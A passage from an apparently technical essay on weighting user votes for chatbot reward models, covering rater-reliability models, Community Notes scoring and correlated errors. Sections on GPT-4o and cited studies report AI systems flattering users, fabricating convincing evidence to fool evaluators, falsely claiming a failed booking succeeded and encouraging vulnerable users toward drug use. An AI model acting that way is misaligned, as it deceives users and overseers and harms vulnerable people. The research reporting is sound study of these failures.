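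The four-user check from the section on identifiability would expose the problem. Two users from the same group agree on 91% of comparisons and two from different groups on 41%, so their correlations are 0.82 and −0.18. If users 1 and 2 belong to the majority and users 3 and 4 to the minority, c_12 · c_34 is 0.67 and c_13 · c_24 is 0.03. The one-coin model requires the two products to be equal, so the company would know that the model is wrong, but not whether the minority has different tastes or shares a mistake.

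### Preferences and irrationality

A general result explains why more votes wouldn't separate mistakes from different values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

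A user who always votes for the blunter answer may like bluntness and vote for it, may like tact and always vote the wrong way round, or may have no preference and pick blunt answers out of habit. All three explanations predict the same votes. Further observation can't rule any of them out, because the proof holds even when we know how the person would act in every situation.

Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so "likes tact and votes the wrong way round" is about as simple as "likes bluntness". The account in which the person wants nothing is among the simplest, since it needs only a record of what the person does. A realistic account has to specify the strength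 of each human bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes it longer than the absurd ones.

The reversed solution, in which every right answer flips, is a milder case of the same problem. One assumption about the average user is enough to rule it out, because all users share the same right answers. If each user can have their own, the company needs an assumption about each user. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this means giving user j personal scores s_j:

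P(user j chooses A over B) = σ( β_j · (s_j(A) − s_j(B)) )

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Here they determine only the difference multiplied by β_j, the user's rationality. If a user chooses A over B 73% of the time, β_j could be 1, with A scoring 1 higher than B. It could also be 0.5, with A scoring 2 higher, or −1, with B scoring 1 higher, in which case the user prefers B but usually chooses A.

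Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which can't be learned from observation. People often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. The table lists four that a company could make.

| Assumption | What a steady disagreement or a contradiction then means | Where the assumption fails |
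|---|---|---|
| All users share one ranking of answers | Steady disagreement is error | Matters of taste |
| Users vote for what they prefer, apart from random slips | Steady disagreement is preference | Users who believe a falsehood or are swayed by an answer's length |
| Users share the right answers to an identified set of factual questions and are equally careful elsewhere | Errors on those questions measure carelessness everywhere | Users who read closely only when a subject interests them |
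| Tastes are stable and careless clicks are random | Contradictory votes on a repeated comparison measure carelessness | Users whose tastes change or who repeat the same mistake |

The first two assumptions are very strong because each fixes in advance how to interpret every persistent disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the second as a general rule because human biases are systematic. The last two are weaker and don't settle disputes about taste, but they are still enough to identify a user who doesn't read the answers.

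### Narrower targets and separate topics

The simplest remedy is to estimate reliability for factual correctness alone. In the example, the company would use only the factual half of the comparisons, and every user would have an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20. The company doesn't have to separate factual comparisons from matters of taste perfectly. If a tenth of the comparisons labelled factual are really about taste, a minority user's accuracy falls to 0.81 and the weight to 1.45, while a majority user has 0.91 and 2.31. This is unfair to minority users, but their votes still count for the right answer.

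The narrow target doesn't let the company judge the other half, and many comparisons mix the two. A user may knowingly prefer a clear answer with a small error to a correct but unreadable one, and a voting button doesn't show which quality to judge. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that even annotators with instructions may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. A person who always uses one of these meanings is consistent, so a consistency test won't reveal that they interpret the word differently from others.

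Estimating reliability separately for each topic keeps users' votes about taste from affecting how much their votes about facts are trusted. The minority who prefer blunt answers would have an accuracy of 0.9 on facts and close to 0 on tone. But the estimate for tone would still mistake a different preference for error. Their votes for blunt answers would be treated as strong evidence for tactful ones, and a training method that reverses distrusted votes would teach the model the opposite of what they asked for. The company could instead give everyone equal weight on matters of taste, but it would first have to decide which topics those are. It would also need far more votes per user than it is likely to have.

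### Groups and distributions of preferences

The company can also let groups of users have their own right answers, instead of deciding topic by topic. In the example, the agreement rates of 91% and 41% would make the two groups easy to find if users judged enough of the same comparisons. Each user would then have an accuracy of 0.95 against their own group's right answers, and the minority would no longer look hostile. But people who believe the same falsehood also form a group, and so do twenty accounts run by one person. The model would give these groups their own right answers too, so somebody still has to decide which groups should have them.

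A company that trains one chatbot for everyone must also combine the groups' preferences, and ordinary training does this without anyone choosing how. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but that the reward model can't see, such as who cast it. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count:

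Borda count of A = the average, over the other answers B, of the share of votes that A wins against B

Borda count, which scores answers by the share of votes they win against alternatives, ignores how much each voter cares. "Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the well-off students are 80% of users and each loses 1 point when an answer covers the grant, while each low-income student gains 10. The average benefit is +1.2 points, yet the answer that covers the grant gets only 20% of the votes. Weighting users by how often they agree with the majority would further reduce the low-income students' influence.

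Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes, because a vote shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. The ranking learned from votes matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context affects all answers in the same random way. The researchers caution that the average can follow whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous, so a company might not want to use it even if it could calculate it.

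Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

P(A beats B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of votes. If both are 2, it wins 64%. A large standard deviation marks an answer that people judge differently for reasons the model can't see.

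The researchers tested this on a dataset of comparisons by hired raters, some of whom judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on only one half, the answers themselves accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the half. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the presence of two standards without labels showing which comparison used which. They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of cases. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread of scores, so that an answer had to satisfy both standards, reduced this to 20.3% in one version of the method and 13.4% in another, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

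This approach suits anonymous feedback because the company doesn't have to link each person's votes together. Without those links, though, it can't separate differences in taste from carelessness. Random clicking also widens the spread, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count such noise as another form of hidden context. The company still has to find out why users disagree on the cases the method identifies.

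### The Community Notes algorithm

The most thoroughly studied system for separating viewpoint from quality belongs to a social network. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, X published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which let a large political camp push its own notes through. In February 2022 it switched to an algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. The algorithm codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts user u's rating of note n as

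predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a constant for the whole dataset (not the win rate), i_u is the user's general leniency, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a viewpoint axis. The product of f_u and f_n raises the prediction if the user and the note are on the same side of the axis, and otherwise lowers the prediction. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X published notes with an i_n of at least 0.40.

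Nobody tells the algorithm what the axis means. It finds all these numbers together by minimising

sum of (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²)

over all the ratings. The penalty on the i terms is five times as high as the penalty on the f terms, so the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint where it can and by quality only where it must.

Suppose 90 of 100 raters are at +1 on the axis and 10 are at −1, with μ = 0.5 and no differences in leniency. If all of the first group and none of the second rate a note helpful, it has 90% favourable ratings and would have passed the old rule. Ignoring the penalties, the algorithm fits these ratings exactly with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0, so the note stays hidden. If all 100 raters find a note helpful, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5, and X publishes it. In the example of blunt and tactful answers, the viewpoint term would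 account for the votes on taste, and the minority's factual votes would count as much as anyone's.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users who didn't write or rate notes. In December 2021, people who saw a note that the algorithm had picked were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes picked by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Democrats and Republicans also found the new algorithm's notes more helpful, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so its results may overstate how well the chosen one works. A later survey used a lower minimum score for notes than publication required and found a reduction of 26%.

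There is less outside evidence on quality. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, had ten evaluators judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less polarised after the switch, though other changes on the platform could have caused that. According to research cited in *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on the system's use across languages, notes that raters find helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects.

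Because the algorithm requires broad agreement, it often publishes no notes on disputed matters. According to figures that Bertani and colleagues cite, only about 13% of posts with at least one note have a published note, which appears 26 hours after the post on average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes and found that notes about four recent elections were less likely to be published than others.

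People also disagree along more than one axis. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings. The first axis corresponded to the political left and right. A second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, made the model better at predicting ratings it hadn't seen, while a third added almost nothing. They also estimated raters' positions on two axes without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, and the second axis still helped predict how the same people rated those notes. Many questions about vaccines are factual, so sorting comparisons by topic into matters of fact and matters of taste won't remove the influence of viewpoint on the factual ones.

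Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding a second axis wouldn't by itself have gotten the unpublished notes published, because their i_n was low in the two-axis model too. But it would have shown that people at one end of the axis found them helpful, whereas the one-axis model only gave them a low i_n. Chatbot users probably differ in even more ways, such as their preferences for length, tone and caution.

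The first obstacle for a chatbot company copying the algorithm would be that its users rarely rate the same answer. The notes in that dataset had a median of 37 ratings, while an ordinary chatbot answer has at most one. The company could train a neural network to predict i_n and f_n from an answer's text, so that a vote on one answer would also affect the estimates for similar answers, but these studies don't test this approach.

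### Weighting users after removing viewpoint

The formula corrects for users' preferences but gives careful and careless users the same influence. Fitting a rationality parameter β_j to shared scores would not fix this, because in the example β_j would be near or below zero for everyone in the minority. β_j has to measure only the part of a user's judgment that their viewpoint doesn't explain.

X's first, cruder algorithm, from 2022, labelled the notes provisionally, removed users whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of the labels, and fitted the model again. Later that year, X also made the right to write notes depend on how well a person's ratings matched the final outcomes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the minority side of the axis then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before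 and after the change, the correlation between ratings and viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers infer that minority raters had started to vote with the majority to protect their standing. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Chatbot users would have less reason to conform if they never saw a score and never lost a privilege.

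Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting each user by 1/v_u, where v_u is the average squared difference between the user's ratings and the model's predictions. A user who consistently disagrees with others keeps full influence, because the model's viewpoint term predicts the disagreement. In tests on later ratings, the weighting lowered the median prediction error by 28% and the mean by 6%.

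Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue that such weights favor the wrong raters. A partisan who rates every note by its politics is perfectly predictable and gets a high weight, while a thoughtful person whose ratings don't fit on one axis gets a low one. In their data, weights of this kind rose sharply with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was. Alimohammadi and colleagues report better predictions, but this doesn't resolve the objection, since a model can predict partisans' ratings very well without learning which notes are good.

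Goyal and colleagues instead add one number per user, ρ_u, to the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

It measures how strongly a user's ratings respond to quality and starts from a default of 1. Let d be what is left of a rating after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u · f_n. Then

ρ_u = (sum of d · i_n, plus λ) / (sum of i_n², plus λ)

over the notes that the user rated, or 0 if the result is negative. The constant λ sets how strongly the default counts. With λ = 1 and a sum of i_n² of 4, someone whose leftover ratings follow quality exactly has ρ_u = 1, and a pure partisan, whose leftovers have nothing to do with quality, has 0.2. The algorithm then weights each user's d by ρ_u when it estimates i_n.

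The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the original to reach the same accuracy when tested on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so such tests can only check how consistent the estimates are. In simulated data with known quality, ρ_u separated good raters from bad ones with an AUC above 0.94. These results make ρ_u the most promising of the user-specific parameters, but it still depends on the model's axes capturing how people differ. If people differ on something that the viewpoint term leaves out, the smaller group's ratings will follow the estimated quality less closely, and its members will look insensitive to quality.

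### Votes without a stable preference

All these remedies assume that a user has a preference for the company to find. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The researchers looked for both behaviors in PRISM and PluriHarms, where the scores from 0 to 100 came from recruited participants and annotators rather than end users.

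In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to the person having no real opinion. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The 57% covers only cases that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common ratings without a real opinion are overall.

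Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments bias the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter may therefore have removed people with a lenient view of harm along with careless ones, which would again confuse values with error. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

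They also consider the reply that a separate rationality parameter for each annotator could account for the inconsistency. They think a single noise scale cannot distinguish someone with no opinion from someone whose opinion depends on the wording. One number per user also would not capture how the kind of inconsistency varied with the content. All the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk fell into the "no opinion" category, while most of those on moral or political questions seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot.

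A company could test stability by sometimes showing a user the same comparison twice, with the answers in swapped positions. If the user has stable tastes, judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest, the two votes agree with probability (1 + η²)/2. A careful user (η = 1) with unusual tastes always picks the same answer both times, while someone with η = 0.5 does so 62.5% of the time. The test compares users only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise them for having minority tastes. But it takes up users' time, and after ten repeats the agreement rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

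Unstable votes can still be useful when there are many of them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, a company can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. Random votes from people with no preference also do little harm. Suppose 60% of voters have a preference and three quarters of them prefer A, while the other 40% flip a coin. A then gets 65% of the votes and still ranks above B. But if the 40% all choose B, for instance because it is longer, A gets only 45%, and collecting more votes makes the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

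## Mistakes that most users share

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that users err independently, so it cannot represent many users being misled by the same cue, such as an answer's length or flattering tone.

### When the model takes a cue for the truth

Suppose five users judge the same large set of comparisons. Three of them always choose the longer answer, which is the better one 60% of the time. The other two are experts who are right 90% of the time and err independently. The three never disagree and always form a majority, so EM starts by treating the longer answer as right and stays there. It estimates the accuracy of the three at nearly 1. An expert chooses the longer answer either correctly, when it is better, or by mistake, when it is worse:

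0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The model therefore estimates each expert's reliability at 0.58. Its answers are right on 60% of comparisons, although either expert alone would be right on 90%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because "the longer answer is right" fits the votes better than the truth does under the assumption that errors are independent. With three users who follow length, the truth would fit better only if there were at least six experts.

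The company can find a warning sign by checking how often each pair of users agrees.

| Pair | Actual agreement | Agreement the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two users who follow length | 100% | 100% |
| One who follows length and one expert | 58% | 58% |
| Two experts | 82% | 51% |

The two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons. The model uses an accuracy of 0.58 instead of 0.9, so it predicts agreement on only 51%.

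This gap shows that the model is wrong, but only information from outside the votes can show who is right. The votes would look exactly the same if the longer answer were always better and the experts shared an opinion that matched the truth 60% of the time, with each expert following it nine times out of ten.

Knowing every user's accuracy isn't enough either if the company adds up their votes as if they were independent. A user with an accuracy of 0.6 has a log-odds weight of 0.41, and an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, so eleven users who all judge by length would outweigh two experts who agree. Because those eleven users judge the same way, their votes contain no more information than one. A company that counted them as one vote would follow the experts when they agreed and the length-based vote when they didn't, and would be right on 92% of comparisons.

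### Why more users don't help

If the errors of any two users have a correlation of r, the average of M votes is only as precise as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1) · r)

independent votes. With r = 0.1, a thousand users are worth about ten, and no number of users is worth more than 1/r.

Users who share a bias can mislead a majority vote even if their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the worse of two answers is so persuasive that each user, voting independently, has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of 25 users will then be wrong 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 users 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction between bias and correlation for paid raters whose judgment shifts under stress. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift even if raters are independent, and correlation between them also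 makes the average less precise. The paper proposes ways to test for such shifts but has no data from raters yet.

Training can greatly amplify a slight bias in users' votes. Suppose 55% of votes go to the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives that answer a reward lead of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Under this penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds between the two answers by exp(lead/β). With β = 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that gave it half the time before training would give it 88% of the time afterward. Collecting another million votes would make the estimate of the lead more precise but would not remove the lead.

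### GPT-4o and thumbs votes

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. It thinks the votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

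Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, and it went with the users' reactions, a decision it later called a mistake. If the trial users and the people who had left thumbs votes both liked agreeable answers, the trial could only confirm the bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

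Other evidence that training on human preferences increases sycophancy is mostly observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). It often doesn't show whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two.

### What Meta learned from user reactions

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, identify more specific distortions. They describe 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict how users would react to an answer, for example with a thumbs-up or with another message within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions correlated well with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, yet the team found four reasons not to use them directly as a reward:

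- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer. The thumbs classifiers therefore favoured verbose answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Rewarding thumbs would therefore encourage flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier could do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
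- The classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The second finding is consistent with a result from Han and colleagues, whose model learned to say "bye" because users left hearts at the end of chats, though both findings come from Meta.

The company introduces an error when it treats a reaction to a whole conversation as a judgment of the last message, so the users in these examples may have made no mistake. Estimating each user's reliability can't correct this error, because the company makes it with everyone's reactions. Nie and colleagues use the predictions only to help rank candidate answers, and the best answers become training examples. When they generate pairs of answers for annotators to compare, they also filter the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, which reduces the influence of those cues on the vote.

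Such habits can also come from sources other than votes. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 emojis to 0.48 in 120 training steps, which the researchers attribute to its copying the style of earlier messages.

The team also learned to treat a large gap between its two reward models as a warning. The model trained on conversations from user traffic rated the twelfth version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations did so 43.7% of the time. In a live test, that version reduced the depth of users' engagement by 2.9%. The team now keeps win rates below 65%.

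### Persuasive wrong answers

Training a model can also lead people to make mistakes they didn't make before. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), paid evaluators judged the output of small language models before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. The table shows how often they approved wrong output.

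| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Questions, judgments by people without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after training, although it was barely more often correct. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models' answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong choices. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models'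 output misled people far less often.

The first row matters most here because the reward came from the votes of ordinary website visitors. Suppose five evaluators judged each wrong answer and voted independently at the average rates. Before training, their majority would approve 44% of wrong answers, slightly fewer than a single evaluator would. After training, it would approve 84%, compared with 70% for a single evaluator, so combining votes would increase errors instead of slightly reducing them.

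The researchers recruited experienced readers and programmers and paid them more for correct decisions. End users might do better because they care about the answer, or worse because few of them spend ten minutes testing a program.

### Errors that users can't see

All users will make the same mistake if the chatbot hides what they need to know. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The users see only the chatbot's message and tend to react badly if it mentions the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. If a thousand users rated that claim, nearly all might approve it, and the Dawid-Skene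 model would estimate that they were highly reliable.

A mistake common to a small group can be just as hard to detect. In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users by hints about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. Only susceptible users rate the harmful answers, so the other 98% have no chance to penalise them. The trained models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed.

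Williams and colleagues tried to solve the problem by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how common such users are. It does show that a training method can find and exploit them even if they are rare.

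### Tests on pairwise agreement

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, developed a test for raters who err together. Let r_ij be the covariance between the votes of raters i and j, which equals the earlier c_ij if each rater votes for A half of the time. The score for a pair is

score_ij = sum over other raters k and l of | r_ij · r_kl − r_il · r_kj |

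As in the earlier four-user check, every term is zero if all the raters err independently. A high score suggests that i and j rely on the same hidden source, such as a shared cue. The algorithm uses the scores to sort raters into groups, each with its own source. Jaffe and colleagues applied the algorithm to data from a competition to detect DNA mutations, where it found strong dependencies between computer programs without using the known answers.

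In the example with five users, however, the test picks out the wrong pair. The two experts score 3.7, and every other pair scores 1.2. The example has only two sources, length and the truth, so the experts look like the unusual pair. The researchers' guarantee for the scores is useful only if there are more than three groups.

A company that tests many pairs of users will also find some that agree often just by chance. A thousand users form 499,500 pairs. If each pair had 20 comparisons in common and a 51% chance of agreeing on each, about 4,000 pairs would agree on at least 16. It is safer to choose a group in advance, such as professional programmers judging code, and compare the average agreement within it with what the fitted model predicts. This still requires several users to judge the same answers.

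### Models of correlated raters

Instead of only testing for dependence, a company can include it in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a formula from the physics of magnets. Let J_j be 1 if rater j votes yes and 0 if not. When the right answer is y,

P(votes) is proportional to exp( sum of h_j(y) · J_j + sum over pairs of W_jk(y) · J_j · J_k )

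Here h_j describes rater j's own tendency to vote yes, and a positive W_jk means that j and k vote yes together more often than the right answer alone would explain. If the W's are the same whichever answer is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that correct for redundant agreement. If they differ, the amount of agreement is also evidence about which answer is right.

Suppose many raters judge whether comments are toxic, and half of the comments are. About 30% of raters call a harmless comment toxic. Most toxic comments are recognised by 90% of raters, but the other 30% use a coded phrase that only 10% notice. Each rater is better than chance on both kinds of comment. If only 10% of raters call a comment toxic, the best conclusion is that it is toxic, because about 30% would have called a harmless one toxic. A rule that assumes raters make mistakes independently labels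 it harmless, and so gets 15% of all comments wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the error of such a rule does not approach zero as the number of raters grows, while the error of the best rule does.

They tested their model on six AI judges rather than human users. It was right on 90% of items in a relevance task, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that treated the judges' errors as independent. On toxicity the figures were 79% and 72%, and on summaries 68% and 61%. With six judges, the most flexible version has 42 values of h and W to estimate. With a thousand users, it would have about a million, so a company would need to model a few shared causes of error instead of every pair of users.

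A company that models the causes of users' shared mistakes would have to choose those causes well. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a perfect one for comparison. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, accuracy estimates differ substantially depending on how researchers model the dependence between the tests' errors. Yet with ten tests or fewer, they can rarely tell from the data which model is right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* therefore recommends that researchers ideally specify the dependence in advance, using what they know about how the tests work. Ignoring dependence biases the estimates, but a simulation in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent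 class models* found that this was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Likewise, a company whose model of its users is flawed shouldn't instead treat one AI judge as perfect.

### Labels where the cue and the truth part

A company that can identify the cue may be able to correct for it without outside labels. In the example, it could record each vote as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B, and fit the two-coin model. Three users now vote "longer" every time, so their votes contain no information about which answer is better, and the model can ignore them. The two remaining experts are too few for the model to estimate their accuracy, but a third would be enough. This method works only for cues that a computer can measure, such as length or position on the screen, so it would miss a persuasive tone that nobody has thought to measure.

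Expert labels can reveal unknown cues if the company chooses the right comparisons. The two experts in the example agree against the longer answer on 33% of comparisons, and they are right in 98% of those cases. If a reviewer labelled ten of these comparisons, nearly all the labels would support the experts, whereas none would if the longer answer were always better. On another 49% of comparisons, all five users agree, so labels there can't show which group to trust. For that purpose, a few labels on disputed comparisons are more useful than many random ones. The company still needs some random labels to find mistakes that everyone makes.

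The reviewer must not rely on the same cue as the users. For example, the reviewer could run a thorough set of tests on code or check a booking against the airline's records. An AI model trained on the same votes may also have learned to prefer longer answers, which is a further problem for methods such as RE-PO that check votes against the model being trained. The company also has to collect new labels as the chatbot changes, because training can teach it new ways to mislead people.

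### Judgments after the outcome

Users can sometimes correct their own mistakes once they see the results of a chatbot's advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 online participants in a simulated shop. Each participant needed a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which products had it. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

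The participants used one of two versions of the chatbot. The researchers had trained one on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, the training feedback came from a language model playing the customer.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
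| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so asking more people at that point would not have shown which chatbot was better. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to exaggerate in ways that participants could only discover afterwards, for instance by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

Simulating the outcome avoids a long wait for the real one, but the simulation has to be independent of what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes. The simulator can still be wrong about the world, and if it makes the same mistake as the users, the simulated outcome will confirm that mistake.

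A company that waits for real outcomes must connect the later judgment to the original answer, which is difficult if it removes user IDs. It also needs questions with outcomes that users can observe. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, while someone who got a wrong date for a battle may never know. If the company only counts users who come back to complain, it will hear mostly about failures. It could instead ask a random sample of users a specific question a few days later, such as whether a booking was valid, although many won't reply.

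## Dishonest users and coordinated accounts

Most of the bad votes so far came from people who meant no harm. Others vote to change a model's answers or to make a product look better than it is. A reliability model detects some of these dishonest users but rates others as reliable.

| Behaviour | Estimate from a Dawid-Skene model with plenty of overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An account clicks at random | Accuracy near 0.5 | Its votes get almost no weight |
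| An account reverses every vote | Accuracy well below 0.5 | Its votes count as evidence for the other answer |
| An account is honest except about one product | High accuracy | Its lies get nearly full weight |
| One person runs many accounts that vote alike | High accuracy for all of them | One opinion counts many times |

The first two behaviours are easy to handle if users are better than chance on average, which rules out the reversed solution. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) shows that an attacker who treats every item the same way does more damage by voting at random than by reversing every vote.

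### Good records and new accounts

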